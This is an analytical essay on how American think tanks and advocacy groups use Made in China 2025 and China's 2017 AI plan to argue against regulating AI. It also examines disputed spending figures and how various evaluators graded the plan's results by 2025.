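# Made in China 2025 in American Arguments Against Regulating AI

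## What Made in China 2025 set out to do, and where AI stood in it

Several American think tanks that favour free markets argue that the United States should not burden its AI companies with regulation while China's government strongly supports Chinese ones. Their writers cite Chinese state plans as evidence of that support. The best known is Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan for upgrading manufacturing that China's government issued in May 2015.

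Much of this writing comes from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, and from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that supports free markets and limited government. At Mercatus, Adam Thierer wrote a book-length defence of "permissionless innovation", the principle that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with any harms afterwards. He moved to R Street in 2022.

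### The plan and its goals

The State Council, the executive branch of China's central government, meant the plan to fix a manufacturing sector that it called "large but not strong". CSET's *Notice of the State Council on the Publication of Made in China 2025* (2022), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the sector's problems in its opening pages. Chinese factories depended on foreign companies for core technology and high-end equipment, used energy inefficiently, polluted, and had few world-famous brands. Labour costs were rising, richer countries were trying to rebuild their own industry after the financial crisis, and some poorer countries were competing for work that had usually gone to China.

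The remedy was to move up-market in three steps. China would join the ranks of the manufacturing powers by 2025, reach the middle of those ranks by 2035, and stand at the front by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. (Much of the thinking came from Germany's "Industry 4.0" plan of 2013, as Bloomberg's *As Trump Weighs Tariffs, China's Industrial Ambitions Loom Large* (2018) noted.) Economists call this industrial policy: government action meant to shift an economy toward chosen industries. The State Council chose ten:

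- new-generation information technology, including chips, communications equipment and industrial software
- high-end computer-controlled machine tools and robots
- aviation and aerospace equipment
- offshore engineering equipment and high-tech ships
- advanced rail equipment
- energy-saving and new-energy vehicles
- electrical equipment, such as power generators and grid technology
- agricultural machinery
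- new materials
- biotech, pharmaceuticals and advanced medical devices

The plan's headline target was for China to have "independent assurance" of 70 percent of its core basic components and key basic materials by 2025, after reaching 40 percent by 2020. The target covered only the parts and materials that go into machines, where the drafters thought China was heavily dependent on foreign suppliers. It set no share for finished cars, aircraft or computers.

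People who follow the plan closely disagree about how much self-sufficiency mattered at the start. The Wire China (2025), a business magazine, holds that it became a primary goal only as relations with the West soured. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a May 2025 report by the research firm Rhodium Group for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes replacing foreign products as central from the beginning. The 70 percent goal supports Rhodium's reading, although the emphasis on self-sufficiency clearly grew later.

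The State Council promised companies simpler approvals, lower taxes and a ban on unreasonable charges. It also promised to make them report accidents involving consumer goods, blacklist those that broke quality rules, and enforce mandatory national standards more strictly. Its officials evidently thought regulation was compatible with industrial ambition.

### The Green Book

The official text sets many numerical targets for manufacturing as a whole. For instance, research spending was to rise from 0.95 percent of manufacturers' revenue in 2015 to 1.68 percent in 2025. But the text gives no figure for the share of any market that Chinese companies should hold.

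An advisory committee on manufacturing strategy published those figures in October 2015 in a separate technical roadmap, known as the Green Book after the colour of its first cover. 25 academics and more than 400 specialists and people from industry contributed to it. Bloomberg described the roadmap as 296 pages full of targets. Chinese companies were to take 70 percent of the home market for industrial robots. In chips, they were to hold 80 percent of the home market and 56 percent of the world market by 2030.

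Quoted figures vary with the edition and the target year. For electric vehicles, Bloomberg gives the target as 90 percent of the home market, while the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026) gives 80. Writers also tend to attribute the roadmap's numbers to the official plan. ITIF (2017), a Washington technology-policy think tank, told US trade officials that the strategy called for 80 percent of the home market in high-end machine tools and 50 percent in industrial software, but neither number is in the State Council's text.

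Keeping the two documents separate was convenient for Beijing because China had belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 2001. WTO rules forbid subsidies that depend on a company buying domestic goods over imported ones, and they require members to treat imports no worse than local products. An official target that reserved most of a market for Chinese producers would have given a complaining country evidence for its case, while an unofficial one could serve the same purpose with less legal risk. Jeremie Waterman of the US Chamber of Commerce told Bloomberg that the aim was, in part, "plausible deniability".

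Chinese officials reject this, saying that the targets are non-binding and that the official plan applies equally to local and foreign companies. The first claim is hard to accept at face value. The State Council's own plan called for roadmaps in key areas of manufacturing and for a strategic advisory committee, which then wrote the Green Book. Rhodium Group also found that major Chinese banks name the roadmap in their reports as guidance for lending, so the targets can influence lending even if they lack legal force.

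The plan is also hard to score because, according to Rhodium, the roadmap measured self-sufficiency in several ways. It sometimes counted goods made in China, sometimes goods that Chinese companies had designed and produced, and sometimes the share of parts under Chinese control. Goods from a German-owned factory in Shanghai, for example, would count toward the first measure but not the second.

### The tools

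The plan called for the market to lead, "with government guidance". By the end of 2018, Beijing had issued 445 national policy documents to carry out the plan, according to Rhodium Group.

Subsidies lower a company's costs directly, so it can invest more or charge less. Cash grants are the most visible kind, but tax relief grew much faster. Rhodium found that the average grant to a listed company grew by 80 percent between 2015 and 2023, which was slower than the economy, and that companies outside the ten sectors gained at least as much as those inside. Tax benefits for innovation rose by 28.8 percent a year from 2018 to 2022, partly through a "super deduction" that lets a company subtract more from its taxable income than it spent on research.

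State-backed investment funds, which China calls government guidance funds, combine government capital with money from other public and private investors to buy stakes in companies in favoured industries. The company doesn't have to repay the money as it would a loan, and the state often gets a seat on the board. By 2017 there were nearly 800 such funds, worth a combined 2.2 trillion yuan.

Cheap credit probably mattered more than either. The state owns China's large banks, which lend partly according to political priorities. In the plan, the State Council encouraged the China Development Bank to lend more to manufacturers and supported the Export-Import Bank in helping them expand abroad. A company whose state bank is willing to wait for repayment can run losses for years while it builds capacity and cuts prices, which a rival with ordinary lenders usually can't do.

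Government procurement can create customers for new domestic products. A new Chinese machine tool or scanner has no track record, so buyers prefer established foreign brands. The State Council offered the first users of new domestic equipment rewards and compensation for risk, and promised government purchasing that favoured innovative products. In 2018 the US-China Business Council told Bloomberg of growing reports that Chinese public buyers were shutting foreign companies out of tenders. Market-access rules added to the pressure on foreign companies. In several sectors they could sell in China only through a joint venture with a Chinese partner, who could learn from them.

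Chinese companies acquired foreign firms to get technology that would have taken years to develop. The State Council backed overseas mergers and venture investments, and guidance funds helped pay for them. In the most famous purchase, the appliance maker Midea acquired Kuka, a leading German robotics company, in January 2017.

Local governments did much of the work. The State Council told every region to write its own implementation plan, and provinces and cities set up corresponding pilot projects and funds. Local officials kept following the plan's priorities for years. In 2024 the governor of Anhui, a largely rural province, listed his economic priorities for Craig Allen, then president of the US-China Business Council. Allen noticed that the governor was reciting the plan's key industries, according to The Wire China.

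The central government also merged state-owned companies to create national champions, companies that a government favours so they can lead their industry at home and abroad. It supported smaller specialist suppliers, known as "little giants", as well.

### How the name disappeared

At one point the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, mentioned the plan six days out of seven. In 2017 the European Chamber of Commerce in China warned that the plan amounted largely to import substitution, the replacement of foreign goods with domestic ones.

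In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) announced the results of an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair foreign practices. USTR's report mentioned Made in China 2025 116 times, by The Wire China's count, and the report became the justification for the tariffs that opened the trade war.

Beijing stopped talking about the plan around April 2018 and ordered Chinese media to do the same. The policies continued under labels such as "high-quality growth" and "dual circulation", and China met many of the original targets, though not in airliners or the most advanced chips. The Green Book also continued, and Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, published in May 2026, describes a 2023 edition that covers even textiles and household appliances.

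### Where AI stood

Artificial intelligence is not one of the ten sectors, and the phrase does not appear in CSET's translation. The closest reference is one mention of neural networks, the kind of computer model behind most modern AI. They appear alongside quantum computing in a passage on communications equipment.

The text repeatedly mentions "smart manufacturing", which other translators render as "intelligent manufacturing". The State Council made it the plan's "main thrust". In 2015 the term mostly meant industrial robots, computer-controlled machine tools, sensors, and software that ties a factory to its suppliers, though a reader could easily take it for AI. This meaning is clear from the plan's goals. Computers were to control 64 percent of key production processes by 2025, up from 33 percent in 2015, and pilot projects were to halve their operating costs, production times and defect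 rates. Some of these goals might call for machine learning, but none of them was to build AI.

So Rhodium Group is right to describe AI as "not originally part of" the plan. In the summary of *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carter and Crumpler (2019) instead call China's 2017 AI plan part of the Made in China 2025 initiative. But in the chapter itself, they write that the AI plan builds on several earlier strategies, including Made in China 2025, which fits the documents much better. An AI plan from 2016 also supports Rhodium's description, because officials drew it up to carry out a separate policy, "Internet+", according to CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2022).

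The State Council made AI a national goal in a separate document, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, released in July 2017. Its targets come in three stages. The output figures below come from the ChinAI Archive's *The Plan* for 2020 and 2025, and from the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* for 2030.

| Year | Where China should stand | Size of the core AI industry |
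|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the leading countries in AI technology and its uses | 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and a world lead in some fields | 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan, plus 10 trillion in related industries |

Mixing up the two plans leads to bad inferences. The 2015 plan was mainly an attempt to catch up in physical goods that China was buying from foreigners, and its best-known successes, such as electric cars, are of that kind. By contrast, Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, as Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*. Officials told Carter and Crumpler that the AI plan was meant to signal priorities to those companies, not to direct them. Officials had an interest in saying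 so, but Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent did not begin as state enterprises. Success with electric cars is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese policy can do for AI. The plans also have different deadlines, with the AI plan's main goal due in 2030.

The plans overlap because AI needs chips, which come first in the 2015 plan's list. Later policy has drawn the two closer. The government set up an $8.2 billion AI investment fund in January 2025, and Rhodium Group now calls AI a central pillar of Chinese industrial policy. An American author can therefore accurately cite the 2015 plan as background to China's AI effort, but not as China's AI plan.

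The confusion also hides the fact that the State Council put rules for AI into the same plan that was supposed to win China the lead, which bears directly on the American argument. According to Carter and Crumpler's summary, the AI plan called for China to be at the forefront of developing laws, regulations and ethics for AI by 2025.

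## How the argument against AI regulation uses the plan

The writers who cite Chinese planning as a reason not to regulate American AI rarely lay out their whole argument in one place. Across their essays and testimony, it has four premises:

1. China's government is determined to lead the world in technology.
2. Its backing gives Chinese companies real capability.
3. Regulation slows American AI companies down.
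4. The slowdown is large enough to decide which country leads.

People who cite Made in China 2025 to argue against AI regulation conclude that the United States should regulate AI lightly. Most add that Congress should preempt state AI laws by passing a federal law that displaces them.

Chinese plans can support only the argument's claims about China. A reader could accept that Beijing is ambitious and effective and still think that a safety law in California would cost American companies little. The argument also needs an assumption missing from the list, that new rules would prevent little harm beyond what existing laws already prevent. Without it, the argument shows that regulation has drawbacks but not that they outweigh the benefits.

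The claims about China can also lead to a different conclusion, that if state planning works for Beijing, Washington might want to adopt it too. Many American politicians drew that conclusion in 2021, and the Mercatus study that names Made in China 2025 was an attempt to dissuade them.

### A warning against copying China

In June 2021 the Senate passed the $250 billion US Innovation and Competition Act. A commission authorised by Congress wanted $40 billion for AI immediately and thought hundreds of billions more might be needed later. Thierer and Haaland argued against this kind of spending in *Does the United States Need a More Targeted Industrial Policy* (2021). They list Made in China 2025 among China's notable planning documents, alongside two from 2016, and treat all three as part of a model Americans should avoid.

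Thierer and Haaland rely heavily on Barry Naughton, an economist who studies Chinese industrial policy. Naughton credits China's rise to market reforms and finds that the country had essentially no industrial policy before 2006. Since then, they argue, a few officials have made too many of the decisions. Subsidies have attracted fraud, including supposed AI start-ups that speculate in property. The government has also signalled that it will bail out bad investments, which encourages people to make more of them.

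The party has also turned against companies it favoured. In 2020 Xi Jinping personally halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company that Jack Ma controlled, after Ma criticised the government's financial regulation. The next year regulators ordered China's app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app.

Thierer and Haaland saw "little reason to believe" that this experiment would end better than other countries' attempts. They thought the United States was clearly ahead in AI, with about 10,300 top researchers to China's 2,500 and 65 of the 100 leading start-ups. They granted that China was good at putting AI to use. In Hangzhou, for example, an AI system that directs traffic had sped it up by 15 percent. But they thought China had not kept up because state control had probably held back its innovation.

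Opponents of AI regulation use Japan as their main historical example. In the 1980s, many Americans expected planning by Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry to make the country technologically dominant. The author Clyde Prestowitz called Japan "a kind of automatic wealth machine", and in 1987 members of Congress smashed Japanese electronics with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn.

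The fears turned out to be exaggerated. Japan backed an analogue standard for high-definition television, which its industry abandoned in 1994 because digital was winning. The ministry's Fifth Generation project, begun in 1982, was meant to advance supercomputing and AI. After ten years and $400 million, the ministry shut it down and offered the software to anyone who wanted it. In 2000 a research institute inside Japan's finance ministry concluded that the Japanese model had been "the cause of our failure".

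The comparison is a good warning against assuming that government plans succeed, but it is weaker as a forecast about China. The Fifth Generation project failed largely because officials misjudged which technology would matter, whereas Chinese AI companies now build the same kinds of models as their American rivals. Thierer and Haaland also concede that Japan did very well in cars, steel and electronics. They think those industries would have grown substantially without state direction, but there is no way to test that.

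Thierer had made a shorter version of the case for a general audience in *A global clash of visions*, an op-ed in The Hill that names no Chinese plan. His list of publications in *America Shouldn't Follow EU's Lead on AI Regulation* (2022) dates it to 4 May 2021. He compares three models. Chinese companies the state favours have a fair amount of freedom until they cross party leaders. Europeans regulate before anything has gone wrong, and had just proposed a long new law on AI. Americans won the internet era through permissionless innovation, openness to immigrants and plentiful venture capital.

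The evidence that regulation slows companies comes from Europe, while China is mainly the reason to worry about slowing them. The European evidence is suggestive, but immigration and venture capital could explain much of the difference between Europe and the United States. In the Mercatus study, Thierer and Haaland also name American consumers' greater purchasing power as a possible cause.

### After DeepSeek

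On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-source model that competed with leading American ones at a much lower reported cost. A week later, US stocks lost about $1 trillion, which some market watchers attributed to R1.

Thierer (2025), by then at R Street, testified about DeepSeek to a House subcommittee in April. He said he was as "stunned" as its members by how fast China had caught up. He noted that Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Manus had all announced powerful systems within two months of R1's release. He cited the 2017 AI plan's goal for 2030 as evidence of Chinese intentions. He also accused Beijing of stealing intellectual property and of exporting digital authoritarianism through its technology investments abroad.

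Thierer links the plan to DeepSeek's R1 model. He suggests that R1 should perhaps not have surprised anyone, because the Communist Party had announced its ambitions years earlier. But he doesn't identify a subsidy, loan or order that helped DeepSeek build R1. If a private company succeeds after a government announces a goal, that is weak evidence that the government caused the success.

His proposals are mostly about the United States. He wanted Congress to support open-source AI, competitive energy markets and skilled immigration. He also asked for a national framework that would either preempt the "patchwork" of almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals or place a moratorium on them. Critics use "patchwork" to mean many differing state laws that apply to the same company at once. He again rejected American industrial policy: "We won't beat China by copying China."

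Thierer developed the moratorium idea in May, in *Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"* (2025), his testimony to another House subcommittee. He named no Chinese plan and mostly criticized the European Union and California. He said that Europe had ruined its own technology sector with regulation and now "wants to hobble America's", and that American states were about to repeat the mistake.

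His remedy was a "learning period moratorium", a ban on new AI-specific regulation, chiefly by the states, for a set number of years. As precedents, he cited a 1998 law that stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on the internet and a 2004 law that held back regulation of commercial human spaceflight. States could still pass rules that applied to all technologies alike, as long as these didn't interfere with interstate AI commerce. Comments that the R Street Institute (2025) sent to the White House in March had proposed limiting new federal rules too.

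In the May testimony, Thierer also defends the assumption that new rules would prevent little harm. He argues that consumer protection, civil rights, product recall and common law already apply to AI, and quotes the Massachusetts attorney general to that effect. AI is therefore not lawless, but existing laws may not cover every serious risk. Some of the state bills he opposes are about the safety of the most advanced models, where older law has been tested least.

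The least supported claim is that regulation could decide the race. In April Thierer warned that if fear-based policies impede American AI, "China wins". In July 2025 the R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* predicted that America would lose unless Congress protected the industry from state mandates. The article does give reasons to expect these mandates to be a real burden. One survey of state proposals found 57 different definitions of AI or automated decision systems, and four states accounted for about a quarter of pending AI bills.

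Most bills never become law, so counting them exaggerates the burden of state regulation. R Street and Thierer also don't estimate how many months state laws would delay American companies, or how many months ahead of Chinese companies those companies are. Without both numbers, nobody can tell whether the delay would be long enough for Chinese companies to catch up.

The argument has had some political success. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate removed it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order favouring a uniform federal policy, and his administration proposed a national framework the following March, according to The Oxford Blue's *How did AI turn political* (2026).

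### The trillion-dollar figures

Other groups cite very large spending figures to make the Chinese threat more vivid. In a report covered by Florida Politics, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that says it defends American technology leadership, warned of "$1.4 trillion in state investment" behind China's bid for AI supremacy. The group recommended avoiding burdensome regulation and limiting antitrust action to cases with clear evidence of harm to consumers.

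The number probably comes from the spring of 2020, when Beijing was promoting "new infrastructure" to revive the economy after the first wave of Covid. The South China Morning Post's *China has new US$1.4 trillion plan to seize the world's tech crown* (2020), a Bloomberg story, reported an estimated 10 trillion yuan of investment over six years. It also linked the programme to the aims of Made in China 2025.

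According to Meinhardt (2020), *China bets on 'new infrastructure'*, analysts at a government-affiliated think tank and a securities firm had estimated total investment in new infrastructure at 10 to 17.5 trillion yuan. This was not a state budget for AI. The official definition of new infrastructure also included 5G networks, charging stations for electric cars and science parks, and Beijing expected private companies to pay for much of it. Tencent alone promised 500 billion yuan.

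A later Chinese estimate of 10.6 trillion yuan also combined public and private spending. KrASIA's *China to pump USD 1.6 trillion into tech infrastructure through 2025* called the amount "not particularly extraordinary", because the world was about to spend $3.75 trillion on information technology in a single year.

*Race For The Future*, a report from the Lexington Institute, a Virginia think tank that works mainly on defence, doubles the sum to $2.8 trillion. It describes a "three-part plan" that Xi launched in 2015 to replace America as the leading technology power by investing that money, stealing intellectual property, and making other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The State Council issued Made in China 2025 that year, but that plan doesn't match the report's description and has no such budget.

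Half of the $2.8 trillion is supposed to be state-driven spending from 2020 to 2025, which matches the new-infrastructure estimate. The other half is supposed to flow into China's AI sector by 2030. The online version of the report cites no source for either half, but the second probably comes from the 2017 AI plan's 2030 target for related industries, 10 trillion yuan, or about $1.4 trillion. *China Accelerates AI Dominance Push With $140B Industry Target by 2030* (2025), an article on a financial website, gives the same dollar amount as the expected size of those industries. If Lexington took its figure from either source, it mistook the size of an industry for investment in it, and added that to an estimate that includes spending on charging stations and many other things.

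The Chinese government spends heavily, but less than these totals suggest. Its 2025 national AI fund is worth $8.2 billion. Private AI investment in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $258.9 billion in the United States, according to Stanford figures that Futurism reported.

Thierer's figures also conflict with American Edge's. In remarks published as the R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* (2025), he expected the largest American AI companies to spend $400 billion that year, more than 12 times what China had spent the year before. By that estimate China spent at most about $33 billion, whereas American Edge's figure of $1.4 trillion over six years averages more than $230 billion a year.

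American Edge's claims are worth checking because it has received money from Meta, which builds AI models and has opposed major efforts to regulate them. Competition Policy International's *Meta Donated to Lobby to Fight Antitrust Bills* reported that the group's first tax filing showed a single donation of $4 million, and that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, inferred that Meta may have founded the group. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* reported that Meta contributed $38 million over the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. American Edge received another $47.5 million in 2021–22, but it can legally keep the source secret.

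American Edge used fear of China in its advertising before it targeted AI regulation. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Investigation* (2022) describes earlier ads that invoked China to turn lawmakers against antitrust enforcement. Transformer found that American Edge ran more than 150 Facebook ads against AI regulation in the first half of 2024. One of them called such regulation "pro-China legislation". Doug Kelly, the group's chief executive, replied that China had a $1.4 trillion plan to supplant the United States and that Americans needed to know about it.

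Allies also repeat Kelly's claims. Lexington cites an American Edge poll, and Thierer took the phrase "authoritarian tech offensive" from an article by Kelly. Meta's funding doesn't make American Edge wrong about China's ambitions, but the group misinterprets the $1.4 trillion figure.

### How often the 2015 plan appears

References to Made in China 2025 by name are rare in this literature. The table shows which Chinese plans the main texts rely on.

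| Text | Chinese plan | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| The Hill, May 2021 | None | Keep permissionless innovation |
| Thierer and Haaland, November 2021 | Made in China 2025 and two plans from 2016 | Avoid targeted industrial policy |
| Thierer, April 2025 | 2017 AI plan | Preemption or a moratorium |
| Thierer, May 2025 | None | Learning period moratorium |
| R Street Institute, July 2025 | None | Action by Congress against state AI laws |
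| Lexington Institute | 2017 AI plan and an unnamed plan from 2015 | Light-touch regulation, with public support for research |

One reason is that Americans began to fear losing an AI race in 2017, when the State Council published its AI plan, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. That plan also suits an argument about AI better than the 2015 plan does. The 2015 plan still matters to the argument because its deadline has passed, so people can check whether Chinese planning delivered what it promised. They can't yet do that with a goal for 2030.

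### Wasteful planners and dangerous rivals

In June 2024 Thierer told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that American AI companies had a firm lead. Ten months later he testified that China had caught up, but he did not revisit the Mercatus study's explanation of why China had lagged.

The two positions are compatible up to a point, because a government can waste enormous sums and still be a dangerous rival. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to which Thierer compares R1, but its planned economy still failed. DeepSeek may also owe its success more to its engineers than to government planners. Thierer quotes an analyst who wrote that policy "cannot weaken the minds of China's finest researchers". On this view, freedom is America's advantage whether China is behind or has caught up, so Thierer's advice can stay the same.

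However, this doesn't explain how China caught up. If state control caused China's lag in 2021, China should have stayed behind unless the control loosened. Thierer doesn't argue that it did, and he describes R1 as censored by design to satisfy the party.

American regulation is not an obvious cause either, since China closed much of the gap while American rules were still fairly light. President Biden's executive order on AI, which Thierer considers fear-based, was already several months old when Thierer put American companies firmly in the lead, and California's governor vetoed a major AI bill later that year. Thierer could answer that heavier rules would have made things worse, but light regulation was evidently not enough to preserve the lead.

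American Global Strategies (2026), an advisory firm, offers an explanation that would fit the argument better. It says that Chinese industries are "paradoxically very lightly regulated" despite the totalitarian state, and that this makes them cheaper and faster. But Thierer and Haaland's stories about Ant and Didi suggest otherwise. So does the International Center for Law & Economics' *US-China AI Competition in the Spotlight*, which contrasts America's deregulatory AI plan with a Chinese proposal to balance development against security. So people who want America to deregulate to beat China disagree about how heavily China regulates.

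If DeepSeek succeeded without much help from planners, the Chinese plans are evidence of little more than what Beijing wants. Thierer recommended light regulation when he thought China was behind and again when he thought it had caught up. A policy can be right in both situations, but then it has to be justified by how regulation affects American companies.

Thierer and Haaland quote a 1992 *New York Times* article in which some American computer scientists privately admitted that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat from Japan's Fifth Generation project to get government money. People who warn about China to get lighter regulation invite the same suspicion. Thierer can fairly reply that R1 was a finished product that anyone could download and test, but American Edge can't say that about the $1.4 trillion plan it cites.

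## What the plan achieved by 2025, and at what cost

By 2025 Chinese companies led the world in electric cars, solar panels and shipbuilding. They still couldn't make the most advanced chips, and China's new airliner flew on foreign engines. This record tests the American argument's premise that state backing produces real capability. Several groups have graded the plan, and their grades differ widely.

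### How evaluators graded the plan

The most generous assessment of the plan is the South China Morning Post's April 2024 investigation, *Made in China 2025*. The newspaper compiled more than 260 goals from official books and other sources and checked how many China had reached.

Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, are much stricter. They work for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, though the commission hasn't necessarily endorsed their conclusions. Using targets from the 2015 Green Book, they looked at Chinese companies' share of world markets, how much China sources at home, and whether it had developed particular technologies on time.

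Rhodium Group considers the targets somewhat arbitrary, so it also asked more broadly whether China depends less on imports and foreign companies, and whether Chinese companies can compete abroad and lead in technology. It followed a few representative products in each sector and surveyed members of the US Chamber of Commerce.

The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China's *Made in China 2025* (2025) combines desk research with reports from member companies and places each sector on a scale from dependence to leadership. Mischer's *Made in China 2025*, a commentary for the Berlin research institute MERICS, sorts the sectors by market share and by how much foreign technology they still need.

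| Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|
| South China Morning Post | About 86 percent of goals met |
| Blaugher and colleagues | Goals broadly met in about half the sectors |
| Rhodium Group | Strong on all four questions in rail and power equipment, uneven elsewhere |
| European Union Chamber of Commerce in China | Leadership in three sectors, significant reliance on foreign suppliers in seven |
| Mischer | High success in three sectors, moderate in five, limited in two |

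"About half" is a generous summary of the commission staff's own tables, which list 40 goals. China met 14 and missed 19, and the results for the other seven were mixed or unclear. Space equipment is counted as a successful sector of its own, but the State Council had put it in the same sector as aviation, and China missed all seven aviation goals in the tables.

### Why the grades differ

The newspaper's percentage depends most on the choice of targets. It gives a record-breaking magnet for medical scanners the same weight as the machines that make advanced chips. The newspaper also published only some of the successes and failures, so readers can't check the total.

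The State Council's targets were easier to reach than the Green Book's. According to the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, manufacturers spent 1.71 percent of revenue on research in 2023, just above the 2025 target. Computers controlled 64.9 percent of key production processes in 2024, also just above target. China did worse on the environment, reusing 57 percent of its solid industrial waste in 2022, which was less than in 2015 and far below the goal of 79 percent. Success on the industrial targets doesn't show that China depends less on foreign suppliers, because a factory can modernise with German machines.

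The plan's main target, domestic supply of 70 percent of core components and materials, is a better test of independence, and China seems to have missed it in several industries. Blaugher and colleagues found that Chinese suppliers provided only about 30 percent of robot components. Foreign companies controlled 90 percent of China's market for high-end ball screws, which turn a motor's rotation into precise straight-line movement.

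Evaluators also disagree about what counts as Chinese. Foreign companies held roughly 80 percent of China's market for CT scanners in 2022, but imports met only about 40 percent of demand, because those companies had moved production to China. Rhodium Group therefore found that China had been more successful at cutting imports than at replacing foreign companies.

Sources disagree about robots in a similar way. The Wire China counted them as a success because Chinese factories have installed so many, while the commission's staff focused on Chinese brands missing their target of 70 percent of the home market. The staff report gives those brands 51.6 percent in the first three quarters of 2024, and the European chamber gives them 48.4 percent for 2024. The two figures add up to exactly 100, so one may be the foreign share, copied by mistake. Both are well short of the target.

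Most of the graders have a stake in the result. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post. The two chambers represent foreign companies that have lost business in China, and they benefit from showing that Chinese policy is unfair and wasteful. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken announced "incredible and alarming progress" nine months before the commission's staff published their scorecard. The graders also share a source. According to the preface to Rhodium Group's 2026 report, the US Chamber translated the Green Book in 2015 and circulated it to other institutions. The graders have different interests, but they all treat electric cars as a success and large airliners as a weakness.

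### Electric vehicles

The Green Book called for Chinese companies to sell 3 million new-energy vehicles, a category that includes plug-in hybrids, in 2025. They sold 3.5 million in 2021. BYD's sales alone rose from about 69,000 in 2015 to 4.27 million in 2024.

Chinese brands were also supposed to take 80 percent of the home market. Blaugher and colleagues estimate from global sales that they had about 91 percent in 2024, and Mischer gives 90 percent for the first half of that year. Rhodium Group gives only 52 percent for 2023. The share can't plausibly have jumped nearly 40 points in a year, so the sources probably count different things. Rhodium also lists these vehicles among the sectors where China reached its market-share goals.

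The government supported producers and buyers. Carmakers got grants, cheap loans, and discounted land and electricity. Buyers got rebates, tax exemptions and faster registration, while cities bought electric buses and taxis and helped pay for chargers. From 2015 to 2019, a car qualified for subsidies only if it had a Chinese-made battery, and the list of recommended suppliers left out Samsung, LG and Panasonic. This gave Chinese battery makers a protected market just as demand began to grow rapidly.

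The plan put fuel-efficient petrol cars in the same sector as electric cars, but China missed its targets for them, and foreign companies still held around 60 percent of its petrol-car market in 2024. China did worse with petrol cars partly because officials had lost interest in the technology. But Chinese carmakers also faced rivals with decades of experience in petrol engines, whereas almost everyone was new to electric cars.

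### Semiconductors

The chip figures in the Green Book were projections, although most people treat them as targets. The Green Book projected that Chinese producers would supply half of the home market by 2020. The actual share was 16.6 percent, and in late 2025 the commission's staff expected it to reach about 30 percent by the end of the year. The staff quoted two semiconductor analysts who thought the projections had rested on "highly questionable assumptions" from the start.

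Missing an unrealistic target is weak evidence about China's capability, which grew quickly in older kinds of chips. These chips go into cars, appliances and many weapons. China's share of world capacity for older logic chips rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. By early 2024 the state-owned company SMIC had become the world's third-largest contract chipmaker, though with only 6 percent of the industry's global revenue.

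The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. In 2025 the Dutch company ASML was the only supplier. The United States and its allies restrict sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China. SMIC has made fairly advanced chips for Huawei by pushing older machines to their limits, but the process is inefficient. Chinese toolmakers met about 16 percent of the country's demand for chipmaking equipment in 2024, against a goal of 50 percent by 2020. China's imports of this equipment more than tripled after 2015 because it was building more chip factories and couldn't make all the tools they needed.

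Some of the production inside China is also foreign-owned. South Korean companies own about 62 percent of the country's memory-chip output, according to Rhodium Group.

China's state-led investment in chips passed $150 billion by 2024, roughly three times what the United States set aside for chip production under the CHIPS and Science Act. China built a large industry in mature chips with this money but did not become self-sufficient in the advanced chips that AI needs.

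### Commercial aircraft

COMAC, a state-owned company, was supposed to deliver 150-seat jets by 2020, but its C919 did not enter service until 2023. COMAC delivered 13 of them in 2024, enough to meet 7 percent of Chinese demand. The goal was 10 percent by 2025.

The C919's engines come from a French-American joint venture that needs a US licence to export them. The Chinese replacement was due by 2025 but had still not flown on a C919 that November. Rhodium Group cites a 2020 count in which American companies made up almost three fifths of the aircraft's top suppliers and European companies another third. It finds that these shares have changed only marginally since.

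COMAC reported more than 1,000 orders for its C919 airliner, but only Chinese-owned airlines had confirmed theirs. The plane burns more fuel than its rivals and can't fly as far. European regulators don't expect to certify it before 2028.

The state's role is clearer in commercial aircraft than in any other industry. ITIF's *Testimony to House Oversight on Defending America from Chinese Political Warfare* (2024) argues that market forces would never have supported COMAC, because the company can survive only with huge subsidies and an assured home market. So the C919 exists because of government support. The government got an aircraft that Chinese airlines will buy, and perhaps the experience to build a better one.

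### The costs

China spent 1.7 percent of GDP on industrial policy in 2019, more than it spent on defence. That figure covers all industrial policy, including the 2015 plan. Rhodium Group cites research estimating state support at 4.5 percent of company revenue in the sectors studied, compared with an OECD average of 0.69 percent. Neither figure fully captures the benefit of state banks that are willing to wait longer for returns.

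Much of the spending went into duplicate projects. When Beijing makes an industry a priority, many provinces and cities back their own local company in it. Local governments often rescue these companies when they would otherwise shrink or close, so the industry can still produce more than it can sell. Companies then cut prices to keep their factories busy. People in China call this "involution", meaning competition in which companies keep investing more without earning more.

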